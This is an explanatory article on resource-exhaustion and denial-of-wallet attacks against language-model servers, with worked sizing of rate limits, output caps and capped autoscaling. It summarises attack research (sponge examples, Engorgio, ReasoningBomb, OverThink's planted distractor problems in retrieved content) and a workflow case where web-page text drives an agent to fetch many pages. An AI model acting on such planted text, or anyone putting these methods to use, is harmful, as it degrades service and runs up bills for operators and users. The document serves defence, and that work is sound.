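# Limiting resource exhaustion attacks on model servers with rate limits, input checks, timeouts and capped autoscaling

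## What does it mean to exhaust a model server?

A model server is one or more machines that run a trained AI model to answer requests sent over a network. This work, called inference, runs mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are expensive to rent and can process only a limited number of requests at once. A resource exhaustion attack uses up that capacity, or the money that pays for it, with requests that take far more resources to answer than to send.

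The weakness is older than language models. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, has a general entry for products that let an adversary use excessive resources "without requiring the adversary to invest equivalent work". Language models are especially vulnerable to it because of how they produce text.

### How a server answers a request

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often parts of words. Each request includes a prompt, which contains the user's question and anything the application adds, such as standing instructions, the conversation so far or retrieved documents. The server processes the prompt's tokens together, in one pass through the model or a few large ones, which GPUs do quickly. The model then produces the first token of the answer. The wait until then, including any time in a queue, is called the time to first token.

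The model generates the rest of the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on everything before it, so a 1,000-token answer normally takes about 1,000 further passes, which the server can't run in parallel. Generation stops when the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches the output cap, the largest number of tokens the server will generate for one request. Many current models also generate long reasoning that the user never sees. Those tokens take the same work as visible ones and count towards the cap.

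Recomputing all the earlier text at every pass would be very wasteful. The server instead keeps some intermediate results for each earlier token in GPU memory. This store is the KV cache (for "keys" and "values", the two sets of numbers it holds), and it grows with every token. In a standard design its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

A fairly small model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number needs about 131 kilobytes of memory for each token. A request with 3,000 tokens of prompt and answer uses about 0.4 gigabytes, and 64 such requests use about 25 gigabytes, nearly a third of the memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

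The server runs 64 requests at once because the GPU has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers set during training) at each pass, which takes about as long for one request as for several dozen. Serving one request at a time would leave most of the GPU idle. An older method ran a group of requests together and waited for the longest answer before starting the next group. With continuous batching, the server admits a new request whenever another finishes. A long answer no longer delays the others, but it keeps its slot (its place in the batch) and its share of the KV cache until it ends. Once the slots or the memory run out, new requests wait.

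A replica is one running copy of the model, with the GPUs it occupies. Larger services run several replicas and spread requests among them. An autoscaler monitors a measure of load, such as queue length, and starts more replicas when load rises and stops them when it falls.

### Why the cost of an answer is hard to know in advance

Some models, such as an image classifier that takes pictures at one resolution, do almost exactly the same arithmetic for every request, whatever the picture shows. The owner can calculate the load by measuring the work for one request and multiplying by the number of requests per second. An attacker has to send a lot of pictures to overload the server, so a limit on the number of requests bounds the damage fairly well.

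Two language model prompts of the same length can lead to a five-token answer and a five-thousand-token answer. The server can count the prompt's tokens on arrival, but the answer's length is unknown until it ends. Operators therefore plan with the spread of past answer lengths. The p99, the length that 99 of 100 answers do not exceed, is more useful than the average because a few very long answers can take up much of the capacity. It describes the long end of ordinary use, where a limit has to be set to stop abuse without cutting off real customers.

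The p99 describes past traffic, though, and an attacker who finds a way to lengthen answers has no reason to stay below it.

### An example service

The example here is a hypothetical service that normally runs 4 replicas, and 8 at its usual peak. Each replica costs $4 an hour and generates 2,000 tokens a second across 64 slots, or 31.25 tokens a second for each request. The p99 length of the service's ordinary answers is 3,000 tokens.

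| Replicas | Slots | Tokens per second | Cost per hour | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 2,000 | $4 | $96 |
| 4 (normal) | 256 | 8,000 | $16 | $384 |
| 8 (usual peak) | 512 | 16,000 | $32 | $768 |

Real replicas write faster for each request when few slots are busy, and reading prompts takes time too. The example leaves both out.

An answer of 3,000 tokens holds its slot for 96 seconds. A full replica writes 7.2 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost the owner about 56 cents and the 3,000-token answer about a sixth of a cent. But 4 replicas can complete only 2.7 answers of that length each second. A client that sends three such requests a second, which any laptop can do, exceeds the service's normal capacity. The queue then grows for as long as the client continues, and other users' requests wait in it.

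### Lost service and lost money

In the case just described, customers lose the service. This is denial of service, the familiar harm from attacks on websites. The owner's bill stays the same, because four rented replicas cost $16 an hour whether they are full or idle.

If the autoscaler has no upper limit, it starts more replicas as the queue grows, the queue shrinks again, and after a few slow minutes customers may notice nothing. Suppose a larger flood, of about 27 long answers a second, pushes the example service to 40 replicas at six on a Friday evening, and nobody looks until eight on Monday morning. Those 62 hours cost $9,920, compared with $992 at the normal size. An attack that harms the victim by running up its bill is called a denial of wallet, whether or not the service fails.

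Security companies describe the same mechanism in cloud software generally. Radware's *Unlimited Resources, Unlimited Damage* warns that exhaustion can set off autoscaling and a sudden jump in infrastructure bills, and uses the older name "Economic Denial of Sustainability". Palo Alto Networks adds that elastic infrastructure hides abusive use until spending crosses a financial threshold. Both firms sell protection against such attacks, so they may overstate the urgency. But readers don't have to trust either firm about the mechanism itself, which follows from paying by the hour for machines that start automatically.

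Many owners rent no GPUs and instead call a model that another company runs. They pay by the token, usually more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. The provider's capacity takes the place of an autoscaler, so a flood of requests directly increases the owner's bill until it reaches the provider's own limits. The bill also lags behind use, so an owner who wants to stop overspending has to act while the work is still running. Microsoft makes this a central point in its writing about cost control for AI agents (programs in which a model takes many steps and calls other software).

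A cap on replicas or spending limits the owner's costs, but an attack can still slow the service. An owner who caps the example service at 8 replicas will never pay more than $32 an hour for them, but a large enough flood will again leave customers waiting. Whoever sets the cap has to decide how much money an hour of normal service is worth.

### How OWASP has classed the risk

Guidance from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, reflects the growing attention to money. OWASP publishes ranked lists of security risks that have no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers often treat them as a baseline. Its list for applications built on large language models has gone through three editions.

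OWASP's 2023 edition ranked the risk fourth, under the name "Model Denial of Service". *LLM04* describes an attacker who uses an exceptionally high amount of resources, which worsens the service for everyone. It mentions higher costs for the host only as a possible additional effect. Much of the entry concerns floods of input that approach or exceed the context window, the maximum length of text a model can handle at once.

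The next edition, dated November 2024, renamed the risk and moved it down to tenth. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers any application that lets users run excessive and uncontrolled inference. Denial of wallet now has its own item and attack scenario, separate from the floods that make a service unavailable. The entry also covers copying a model by querying it many times, which was previously part of a separate entry on model theft. Its recommended defences include limits on input size, rate limits and user quotas, timeouts, and scaling combined with restrictions on queued work. It gives no figures for any of them, which is understandable in a document meant for every kind of application, but choosing those figures is the hardest part.

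OWASP (2026) released the third edition of its LLM Top 10 on 3 August 2026, with Unbounded Consumption in sixth place. The definition has changed little, and the harms are still disrupted service, unsustainable cost and the cloning of models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The entry now emphasises the imbalance between attacker and operator. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes it as saying: "Attackers can trigger disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". Invicti reports that reasoning models, requests that include images or sound, and chains of connected tools all multiply the cost of a single input. Limiting the number of requests is therefore no longer sufficient, and the entry recommends token-aware cost controls, spending caps, and circuit breakers that halt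 a runaway agent.

Sixth place in OWASP's new ranking, up from tenth, mostly reflects the judgement of people who work on these systems and shouldn't be read as a measured frequency of attacks. Respan (2026), a software company that has mapped the three editions onto each other, explains that OWASP gathered 7,714 recorded incidents and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. OWASP gave this record a quarter of the weight in the ranking and a vote among practitioners the other three quarters.

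### Who causes it

The 2026 entry, in the passage that Invicti quotes, names three routes to expensive computation: crafted prompts, stolen credentials and manipulated workflows.

Crafted prompts come from outside attackers and work best against services that are free or charge a flat fee. If customers pay for every token, the attacker pays too, and most of the imbalance disappears. This is one reason attackers want stolen keys, which let them bill their usage to someone else. A sufficiently powerful credential can even let an attacker remove the defences. The 2023 entry describes an incident at Sourcegraph, a company that makes tools for programmers, in which an intruder used a leaked administrator token to change the rate limits.

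An attacker can also exhaust a model server by manipulating a workflow. In OWASP's example, a tool collects information from the web to answer a harmless question, and text on one page leads it to request many more pages, which increases resource use. The attacker never contacts the model server. Every request comes from a legitimate user who has a valid key and doesn't know anything is wrong.

Sometimes there is no attacker. Radware points out that a few heavy users or badly designed client programs can slow a service down for everybody. A typical fault is resending a request as soon as it fails. When the server slows down, more requests fail, the program sends more of them, and the server slows further. An agent stuck in a loop can similarly use up its owner's budget.

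On the server all of these look alike: busy slots, a full cache, a growing queue. So the main defences do not try to work out what the sender intended. They bound what any client can use, and a request meets them in this order:

1. A rate limit bounds how much each client may use in a given period.
2. Input checks refuse requests that are too large or malformed before the model does any work on them.
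3. Execution timeouts, together with the output cap, bound how long one request can hold its slot.
4. Capped autoscaling adds replicas as the total load grows, up to a number the owner has agreed to pay for.

A spending cap backs up these four layers. Once spending reaches the cap, the system refuses further use, whereas an alert only notifies the owner.

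## How can a few requests use up so much capacity?

The example service's typical answer is 400 tokens long. Suppose its owner has left the output cap at 32,000 tokens, the most the model can write in one answer. A request that reaches the cap uses 80 times as many tokens as a typical one, and the service can't predict this from the request's size when it arrives. This ratio of the resources used by a hostile request to those used by an ordinary one is called the amplification factor.

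At 31.25 tokens a second, the typical answer occupies a slot for about 13 seconds and the longest one for just over 17 minutes. The 4 normal replicas have 256 slots in total and can complete 20 typical answers a second. An attacker can keep all those slots busy by requesting one of the longest answers every four seconds, which a person could do by hand. Each of those answers costs the owner less than 2 cents.

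### What the factor measures

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks that make models slow or expensive, define the factor as

M(hostile request) ÷ median of M over comparable ordinary requests.

M can be any measure of resource use, such as tokens, seconds or energy. Requests are comparable if they use the same model, settings and hardware, and ask for a similar kind of task.

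The result depends on the choice of M. In the example, tokens and slot time both give 80, but memory gives 6,400 if the prompt is short. The KV cache grows as the answer does, so an answer 80 times as long occupies on average 80 times as much cache for 80 times as long. In the small model used earlier to work out cache sizes, one 32,000-token answer ends up using 4.2 gigabytes of cache. Sixty-four of them would need about 268 gigabytes, more than three 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold, so a replica may run out of memory well before it runs out of slots. Gu and colleagues describe an attack called Fill and Squeeze, which did more damage by exhausting the shared cache than long answers did by themselves.

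### Why a count of requests misses it

Suppose the service allows each client 60 requests a minute, regardless of how long the answers are. With typical answers, a client at that limit uses 24,000 tokens a minute, a fifth of what one replica can generate. With the longest answers, it uses 1.92 million, which would take 16 replicas, twice the usual peak.

Filtering requests by size doesn't help either, because a prompt that needs a lot of computation can be as short as any other. Gu and colleagues compare this with older attacks on text-matching rules, in which a short, awkward string makes a program take its slowest path. Since the attack increases the computation each request needs, a defence has to limit that computation as well as the number of requests.

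### Sponge examples

Research on this weakness in language models goes back to Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), who investigated in *Sponge Examples* whether inputs of the same size could take very different amounts of energy and time. Their search program started with random inputs, kept those that took the most energy or time, and varied them over many rounds. One version used knowledge of the model's internals, while another only measured energy or response time from outside. They tested the resulting inputs on an ordinary server processor, a GPU and a simulator of a specialised AI chip.

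The effect depended heavily on the task. In three of four translation tests, GPU energy rose 26- to 31-fold and running time rose 23- to 26-fold. In the fourth, from English to French, both rose only about fourfold. When the model had to judge whether a very short sentence was grammatical, energy rose by 11%. The main cause was that the software split the input into more tokens and the model produced more tokens in its output. Image classifiers used only 1 to 3% more energy in the simulator.

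The researchers also tested Microsoft's commercial translator with 50-character inputs. Response time rose from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. The 6,000-fold increase is so large largely because the original time was so short, so the 6-second figure is probably more informative. The researchers sent one request at a time, so the test doesn't show how much other customers would have been affected.

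Shumailov and colleagues concluded that rate limits alone could not protect such a service, because an attacker can make each request take more time or energy without sending more requests. They proposed that the owner measure how much time or energy natural inputs take before launch, then set a cut-off based on the worst case the owner is willing to accept. Any request that exceeds the cut-off ends in an error message.

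This works without any theory of what the attacker is doing, which I think is its main attraction for an operator.

Capping every answer at the example service's p99 length of 3,000 tokens would lower the amplification factor from 80 to 7.5, but it would also cut off one in every hundred ordinary answers.

### Later endings and longer reasoning

Later attacks directly targeted the length of the answer. NMTSloth, a 2022 study of translation models that Gu and colleagues summarise, changed a single character or token of the input so that the model produced its end marker later. This increased running time on ordinary processors by 85% to 3,153%. The study also found that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had a maximum output of 500 to 600 tokens, far longer than a normal translation. Engorgio, from 2024, made open language models write 2 to 13 times as much as usual, typically reaching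 over 90% of the configured limit. Preparing one such prompt took under three minutes on a single GPU, and the attacker could then reuse it.

When an attack makes answers reach the length limit, its factor is mostly that limit divided by the ordinary answer length. Gu and colleagues therefore treat the factor as a property of the deployment as much as of the attack. The factor of 80 in the example likewise depends on the limit of 32,000, which the owner chose.

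An attacker can also make a model's answers run longer by poisoning its training data or altering its weights. An input filter won't catch this, because the fault is in the model. A token limit that the server enforces outside the model still stops the answer.

Hidden reasoning let attackers use much more capacity with each request. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) reports that its most effective prompts led to an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens in tests on ten models, which would hold a slot for more than ten minutes at the example service's speed. The paper puts the increase at 6.5 to 7 times ordinary queries, but the factor is about 16 against simple factual questions, which took 1,222 reasoning tokens, and 4.5 against trickier ones, which took 4,276. Problems from a mathematics competition took 12,338, so a limit low enough to stop the attack early would also stop an honest student who submitted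 one.

Attackers can also prolong hidden reasoning by planting distracting problems in material that an application reads while answering someone else. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and Naseh, 2025) tested this on three sets of questions, and reasoning tokens rose 13-, 46- and 12-fold. The answers still fitted the context, so a user would have had little reason to complain. Images produced a smaller increase, up to 2.7-fold. Newer models also used up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens as their predecessors, at a higher price per token. The victims in *Chatter Attack* (2026) likewise include users who unknowingly pass on polluted documents and pay for the result.

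### Overthinking and drift

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) sorts these attacks into overthinking and unbounded drift, based on what happens to the generated text. In overthinking, the model stays on the task and would stop normally, but writes far more than the task needs. Most attacks on hidden reasoning are of this kind, including ThinkTrap, which works on commercial services. In unbounded drift, the model strays from the task or can't stop, and typically repeats itself. Length alone doesn't distinguish the two, and an answer can begin as overthinking and end as drift.

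The distinction is useful to a defender because repetition is easier to detect than overthinking, which looks like careful work. Once a model starts repeating itself, further repetition becomes more likely, and a monitor can look for the loop and halt it. Zhang and colleagues find that most remedies for overthinking aim to save money on legitimate traffic, and that few are designed to withstand an attacker. A hard limit on tokens restricts both repetition and overthinking.

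Long reasoning can also overload servers without malicious intent. The same survey attributes disruptions at the launch of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to a rush of users and an underestimate of the computing resources its reasoning would need.

### Plain requests with very long answers

The attacks so far mostly relied on specially constructed input. In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) tested how much output plain, readable requests could produce. They defined nine types of prompt that invite exhaustive or open-ended writing and tested them on six open models and three commercial ones: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet. Each model received 100 prompts of each type, plus 100 from a public collection of ordinary conversations for comparison. They ran every prompt four times with a limit of 5,000 new tokens, which gave 4,000 answers per model.

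Answers became longer on all nine models, and many came close to the limit. They reached it most often when the request named an extreme length or asked for text that breaks into unusually many tokens. Ordinary answers rarely came close. They averaged from 310 tokens for Claude Sonnet to 1,933 for GPT-5, so under a 5,000-token limit an answer could grow to at most about 16 times the ordinary average for Claude Sonnet and 2.6 times for GPT-5. The experiment shows how easily an answer can reach a limit, but gives little evidence of how long it would have run without one. The models are also old by now.

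Refusals gave limited protection, because several models declined a request and then still wrote thousands of tokens explaining the refusal or doing part of the task.

Feiglin and colleagues also added a one-sentence reminder to be concise. On ordinary prompts, it shortened the average answer by about 30% for GPT-5 and by over 90% for some other models. GPT-5's answers stayed as good as before, but the share of Gemini's answers that fully addressed the question fell from 93% to 55%. The reminder also shortened many of the excessive answers, but it didn't reliably shorten the worst ones. An instruction in the prompt can lower the average bill, but the model may not follow it, so it can't replace a cap that the server enforces.

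### Which layer can bound which cost

A request can use a lot of capacity because of its input or because of the model's output, and different layers of defense limit each.

| Source of the cost | What it uses | What can bound it |
|---|---|---|
| Long input | Computation before the first token, and KV cache from the start | Input check on the number of tokens |
| Long answer | A slot, and a growing share of the cache | Output cap and execution timeout |
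| Long hidden reasoning | The same, with nothing for the user to see | Output cap that includes reasoning, and execution timeout |
| Large images or files | Preparation of the file, then the same as long input | Input check on dimensions, pages or duration |

Part of the computation grows with the square of the input's length, because the model relates each token to the earlier ones. In the small model, a prompt of 100,000 tokens also fills about 13 gigabytes of cache before the answer begins. An output cap doesn't reduce this computation or memory use. The input check should count tokens rather than characters, because text of the same length can vary in its number of tokens. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, one typing mistake turns a 16-character word from 4 tokens into 7.

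Images and files need two limits. Shrinking every image to a standard size limits the work of reading it, but an image of normal size can still lead to a very long answer, which only the output cap or a timeout can limit. In one study that Gu and colleagues cite, altered images made four models write about eight times as much as usual.

The other two layers, rate limits and capped autoscaling, act on total usage. Capped autoscaling doesn't reduce the compute that any single request uses. A rate limit restricts how often one client can repeat a compute-heavy request, and it does this much better if it counts tokens or money instead of requests, because 60 requests a minute can occupy a fifth of a replica or sixteen replicas.

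## What should a per-client rate limit count, and how high should it be?

The example service limits each client to an average of 50 output tokens a second, including hidden reasoning. A client can save up unused allowance and use up to 14,000 tokens in a burst, enough for four answers at the output cap of 3,500 tokens each, but it can't have more than four requests in progress at once. The owner started with an output cap of 32,000 tokens. The new cap is a little above the p99 output length of 3,000 tokens, and the discussion of timeouts covers the reasons for choosing it.

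### How a token bucket works

Operators often enforce a per-client rate limit with a token bucket, which refills each client's allowance at a fixed rate r up to a maximum b. The token bucket runs on a gateway, the program that receives requests and passes them to the model server.

1. A new client starts with a full allowance of b.
2. The allowance grows by r every second until it is back at b.
3. When a request arrives, the gateway compares its cost with the allowance. If there is enough, the gateway subtracts the cost and admits the request.
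4. If there isn't enough, the gateway refuses the request and subtracts nothing.

The name "token bucket" comes from computer networking, not language models. A bucket can count packets, bytes, requests or money. The example service counts output tokens, so here the two kinds of token are the same.

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university textbook on networks, gives the example of a bucket that gains one unit every 3 milliseconds and holds at most 4. Four packets sent together empty it. After that, the sender can send one packet every 3 milliseconds, or wait 6 milliseconds and send two. If the sender starts with a full bucket and sends a packet every millisecond, five get through and the sixth fails.

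In any period of t seconds, a client can use at most

b + r·t

tokens. Whatever it uses was either in the bucket at the start, which is at most b, or arrived during the period, which is at most r·t. For the example service this comes to 44,000 tokens in ten minutes, 194,000 in an hour and about 4.3 million in a day. The burst makes up a third of the ten-minute figure but only 0.3% of the daily one. So b mostly determines how much load a client can add in the next few minutes, and r determines what it can cost over a day, which is about $2.40 here.

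An owner can control both periods more tightly by making each request pass two buckets, one with a high rate and a small maximum, and the other with a low rate and a large maximum. In the textbook's example, a sender with a backlog gets seven packets through in the first 5.5 milliseconds, roughly one per millisecond, and then one every 5 milliseconds.

When a request exceeds the allowance, the gateway can refuse it, delay it or mark it as low priority. Refusing it is usually best for a model server, because a delayed request still takes up a connection and a place in a queue. The usual refusal is the standard HTTP error 429, often with a header giving the wait time, as *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (2025) explains. With a token bucket, the wait is easy to calculate. If a client has 2,000 tokens left and its next request needs 3,500, it has to wait 30 seconds for the other 1,500.

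A token bucket limits each client to its rate even when the replicas are idle. Fair queueing, which a later section covers, avoids this by dividing free capacity among clients.

### Fixed and sliding windows

A fixed window is simpler. The gateway counts what a client uses and resets the count at the start of each period. Suppose the example service allowed 15,000 tokens every five minutes, which is the same average rate. Without a separate limit on requests in progress, a client could start four capped answers in the last second of one window and four more in the first second of the next. Together they could use 28,000 tokens, twice the intended burst. A token bucket would admit the first four answers and then one every 70 seconds.

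If all windows reset at the same time, every client that has run out of allowance can also come back at once.

A sliding window always looks at the most recent period, such as the last 60 seconds. The exact version stores the time of every request, which takes a lot of memory and processing. Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, describes a cheaper version that he and his colleagues built at Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for other people's websites. It keeps only two counts per client, one for the current minute and one for the previous minute. If a client sent 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one, three quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is

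42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5,

just below a limit of 50.

The estimate assumes that the client spread its 42 requests evenly. In a check on 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, the system wrongly allowed or refused 0.003% of requests, and the estimated rate differed from the real one by 6% on average. But those figures come from ordinary traffic. A client that sent all 42 requests in the last few seconds of the minute would have sent 60 in the past 60 seconds, and the limiter would still have let it through.

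Bucket methods have two settings, which are quite convenient for a model server because b corresponds to a number of long answers and r to a share of a replica. Desgats lists them as a drawback because they are hard to tune.

### Requests, tokens and requests in progress

| Limit on | What it bounds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | Work at the gateway | The length of each answer |
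| Input tokens per minute | Computation spent reading prompts | Long answers to short prompts |
| Output tokens per minute | Slot time over several minutes | Long prompts, and many short answers at the same moment |
| Requests in progress | Slots in use at any moment | Total use over a day |

A limit on requests is still worth having, because the gateway does some work even to refuse a request. But some providers now set no such limit on the model itself. For example, some models on Bedrock, AWS's model-hosting service, have only token limits, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*.

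Input and output need separate limits, or at least separate weights, because writing a token takes far more server time than reading one. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* describes a combined quota in which one output token counts as 5, 10 or 15 tokens for many of the newer models. Microsoft's *Foundation Model APIs limits and quotas*, which covers models hosted by the data company Databricks, limits most open models to 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens a minute. The example service has no input limit because it ignores the time spent reading prompts. A real service would need one, since a client could otherwise send very long prompts and ask for one-word answers.

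Many providers don't count cached input, meaning text whose KV cache the server has kept from an earlier request. The server doesn't process that text again, but its KV cache still occupies GPU memory while the model writes the answer, so a limit that excludes cached input restricts computation better than memory.

The limit on requests in progress restricts short bursts. If a client capped its output at 400 tokens per request, an allowance of 14,000 tokens would let it send 35 requests at once, which would take more than half of a replica's slots for about 13 seconds. With the limit of 4, the client can have only four of those requests in progress at a time.

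### Charging for an answer before its length is known

Gateways usually reserve then settle, which means they deduct the full output cap from a client's allowance when they admit a request and return the unused part when the answer ends. If they deducted only at the end, a client with almost no allowance left could start many long answers.

In the example service, a client with a full bucket sends a question, and its allowance drops from 14,000 tokens to 10,500. The answer is 400 tokens long and takes 13 seconds. The gateway refunds 3,100 tokens and the bucket has gained about 640 in the meantime, so the allowance is back at its maximum. If the answer had run to the cap, there would have been no refund. Microsoft gives a similar example in which Databricks reserves 500 tokens, the answer uses 350, and the other 150 are immediately available again.

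The gateway should base the final count against a client's limit on the output the model generated, even if the client has disconnected. Otherwise an attacker could start long answers, disconnect and get the allowance back.

Reserving tokens in advance can lead the gateway to refuse clients who would have used little. In one of AWS's examples, a request with 4,000 input tokens that count toward the limit and an output cap of 32,000 reserves 36,000 tokens, but only 9,000 are counted in the end. If the client sets no cap, AWS reserves the most the model can write, which may be 64,000 tokens. Clients can avoid this by setting a cap close to the length they expect, which also gives the gateway a better forecast.

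The reservation has to be at least as large as the highest possible final charge, or a client near its quota can exceed that quota. In another of AWS's examples, the client caps output at 1,250 tokens and reserves 5,250, but the final charge is again 9,000. AWS describes the reservation as slightly higher than the final charge, but in this example it is lower, because AWS counts each output token once when reserving quota and five times when calculating the final charge.

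The alternative is to count output tokens as the model produces them. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes a newer service that does this for its output quota and stops the answer midway when the quota runs out. This keeps the client within its allowance but leaves it with an incomplete answer. If the server instead lets running answers finish, they can exceed the allowance by at most the number of requests in progress times the output cap, or 14,000 tokens in the example. That may be acceptable, but only because the server limits requests in progress.

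### How many slots one client can hold

Little's law, which the American researcher John Little proved in 1961, links how often requests arrive to how many are in progress:

average number in progress = arrival rate × average duration.

In almost any system that is stable over time, the average number of requests in progress equals the average arrival rate times the average time each request takes, whatever the pattern of arrivals. At 20 typical answers a second and 12.8 seconds each, the 4 normal replicas have 20 × 12.8 = 256 answers in progress, which fills all their slots.

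A hostile client that always asks for the longest answer can start one every 70 seconds, because 3,500 tokens take that long to arrive at 50 a second. Each answer holds a slot for 112 seconds. On average the client holds 112 ÷ 70 = 1.6 slots. If it asks for 400-token answers instead, it can start one every 8 seconds and each takes 12.8 seconds, which is again 1.6 slots. The answer's length cancels out, so the general result is

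slots held = r ÷ writing speed per request = 50 ÷ 31.25 = 1.6.

With the limit in place, it would take 40 hostile clients to fill one replica's 64 slots, 160 to fill the 4 replicas that normally run, and 320 to fill the 8 that run at the usual peak. Before there was a limit, one person could fill the 4 normal replicas by hand.

These are long-run averages, but a client with a full bucket can do more damage at first. It can hold 4 slots for 112 seconds, so 16 clients that start together can fill a replica for nearly two minutes. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* notes that the combined traffic of N clients is limited to N times the rate and N times the burst, and that the full combined burst requires all of them to send at once. Honest clients rarely do that, but an attacker can easily arrange it.

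The number of slots a client holds also depends on the replica's speed. If a replica slows to half its normal rate, each answer takes twice as long and the same client holds 3.2 slots. Below 12.5 tokens a second per request, the limit of 4 requests in progress becomes the tighter of the two limits and stops the client from taking more slots.

### Choosing the numbers from logs

The limit should be low enough that a single client can't do much harm, and high enough that few honest clients reach it. Operators can use logs of past traffic to see how much honest clients normally use.

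For a given r, the smallest b a client needs is the largest amount by which its token use exceeded the refill (r times the length of the period) over any period in its log. A client that received eight 1,500-token answers in two minutes used 12,000 tokens while its bucket gained 6,000, so it needed a b of at least 6,000. Reservations raise this figure. The most reliable method is to replay the log through a simulated bucket, with every reservation and refund, and count the refusals.

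The next table shows how many of 1,000 legitimate clients the bucket would refuse at least once during one week of traffic. The figures are invented.

| r (tokens per second) | Clients refused, b = 7,000 | Clients refused, b = 14,000 | Hostile clients that fill a replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 140 | 25 | 80 |
| 50 | 120 | 9 | 40 |
| 100 | 112 | 4 | 20 |

Raising r hardly helps when b is 7,000, because two reservations of 3,500 empty the bucket and the limiter refuses a client's third simultaneous request. So b should be at least the output cap times the number of requests allowed in progress, or 4 × 3,500 = 14,000.

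With b at 14,000, an r of 50 inconveniences 9 clients in 1,000. Halving r would double the number of clients an attacker needs, but would inconvenience 16 more customers. The owner can look at nine clients individually, and may find that most of them run scripts and would pay for a higher limit. The owner should also count each client's refused requests, because one refusal in a week is a minor annoyance, but fifty in an hour means the product doesn't work for that customer.

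Logs understate what clients wanted if the service already had a limit or was slow at busy times. They may also contain past abuse, so it's better to fit the limit to 99% of clients than to the heaviest one. The owner should work out the limit again after changing the model, because a new model may write more hidden reasoning for the same question.

A per-client limit can be too high to protect other clients. *Cooldown Landmines* (2026) describes a test, with simulated model servers, of a gateway that allowed each key 15 requests a minute when the shared pool behind it could take only 12. After one client sent 14 requests, within its quota, the next client's request went to a server in Europe instead of one in the United States, where it would normally have gone. By contrast, a client's long-run share in the example service is 50 of 8,000 tokens a second, or 0.6% of normal capacity.

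### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google limit use

Each of the three companies publishes how it limits customers who call its models from their own software. As of late 2026, all three limit both requests and tokens, and none sets a limit for a customer's individual users.

OpenAI limits requests and tokens per minute or per day, and whichever limit a customer reaches first applies. For each request, it counts toward the token limit the larger of the output cap and an estimate of the token count based on the number of characters. Failed requests count too, so a program that keeps resending a refused request uses up its allowance. Limits rise automatically with the credit a customer has bought, through tiers called Build, Launch and Grow.

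Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket with separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them, so setting a high output cap doesn't use up more of the customer's limit. It also excludes most cached input from the input limit. With a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute, a customer whose input is 80% cached can send 10 million.

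For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. A customer who made all 4,000 requests would have an average of 25 output tokens for each, so answers of almost any normal length reach the output limit long before the request limit. At 400 tokens an answer, the customer reaches it after about 250 answers. This output limit is 33 times the example service's, but Anthropic's customers pay for every token and so have less reason to waste them.

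Google limits requests per minute, input tokens per minute and requests per day for its Gemini models. The daily quota resets at midnight Pacific time. Google doesn't list a general limit on output tokens, but it also limits what many paying customers can spend in any ten-minute period, which indirectly restricts long answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic now also restrict how fast use can grow. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Anthropic sets the ceiling at the customer's highest recent use per minute plus a fixed amount. A customer whose use grows too quickly can be refused even while below its ordinary limits. Such a rule should also slow down a thief using a key stolen from a customer who normally sends few requests, though both companies present it as a way to manage traffic.

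A company that builds a product on one of these services still has to limit its own users. The provider treats the company as one customer, so one abusive user can use up the company's whole allowance. OpenAI recommends a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it.

### Who counts as one client

OWASP's 2025 guidance recommends limiting the requests of each "single source entity", but the owner has to decide what counts as one. The gateway could identify clients by API key, account, payment method or IP address, but each has problems.

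A per-key limit helps contain a leaked key or a faulty program, but a customer who can create more keys can get around it. Google therefore applies its limits to the whole project, and OpenAI and Anthropic apply theirs to the organisation, with optional or additional limits for parts of it.

A free service can count requests by IP address without requiring registration, but mobile networks and internet providers often put many customers behind one address because the older type of address has run out. Giotsas and Fayed report in *One IP address, many users* that one address can represent hundreds or even thousands of people, especially in Africa and parts of Asia. If 1,000 of them used the example service and the gateway treated them as one client, they would share about seven typical answers a minute.

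This already happens to people on other websites. Giotsas and Fayed found that Cloudflare's customers rate-limit these shared addresses three times as often as others, even though bots made up a smaller average share of the shared addresses' traffic (7%, compared with 13.1% for the others). An address limit should therefore be much looser than an account limit, and the gateway should apply it mainly to visitors who haven't signed in.

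Accounts are a better basis, as long as they are hard to obtain in large numbers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. They made over 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a per-account limit could easily have missed. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic closed.

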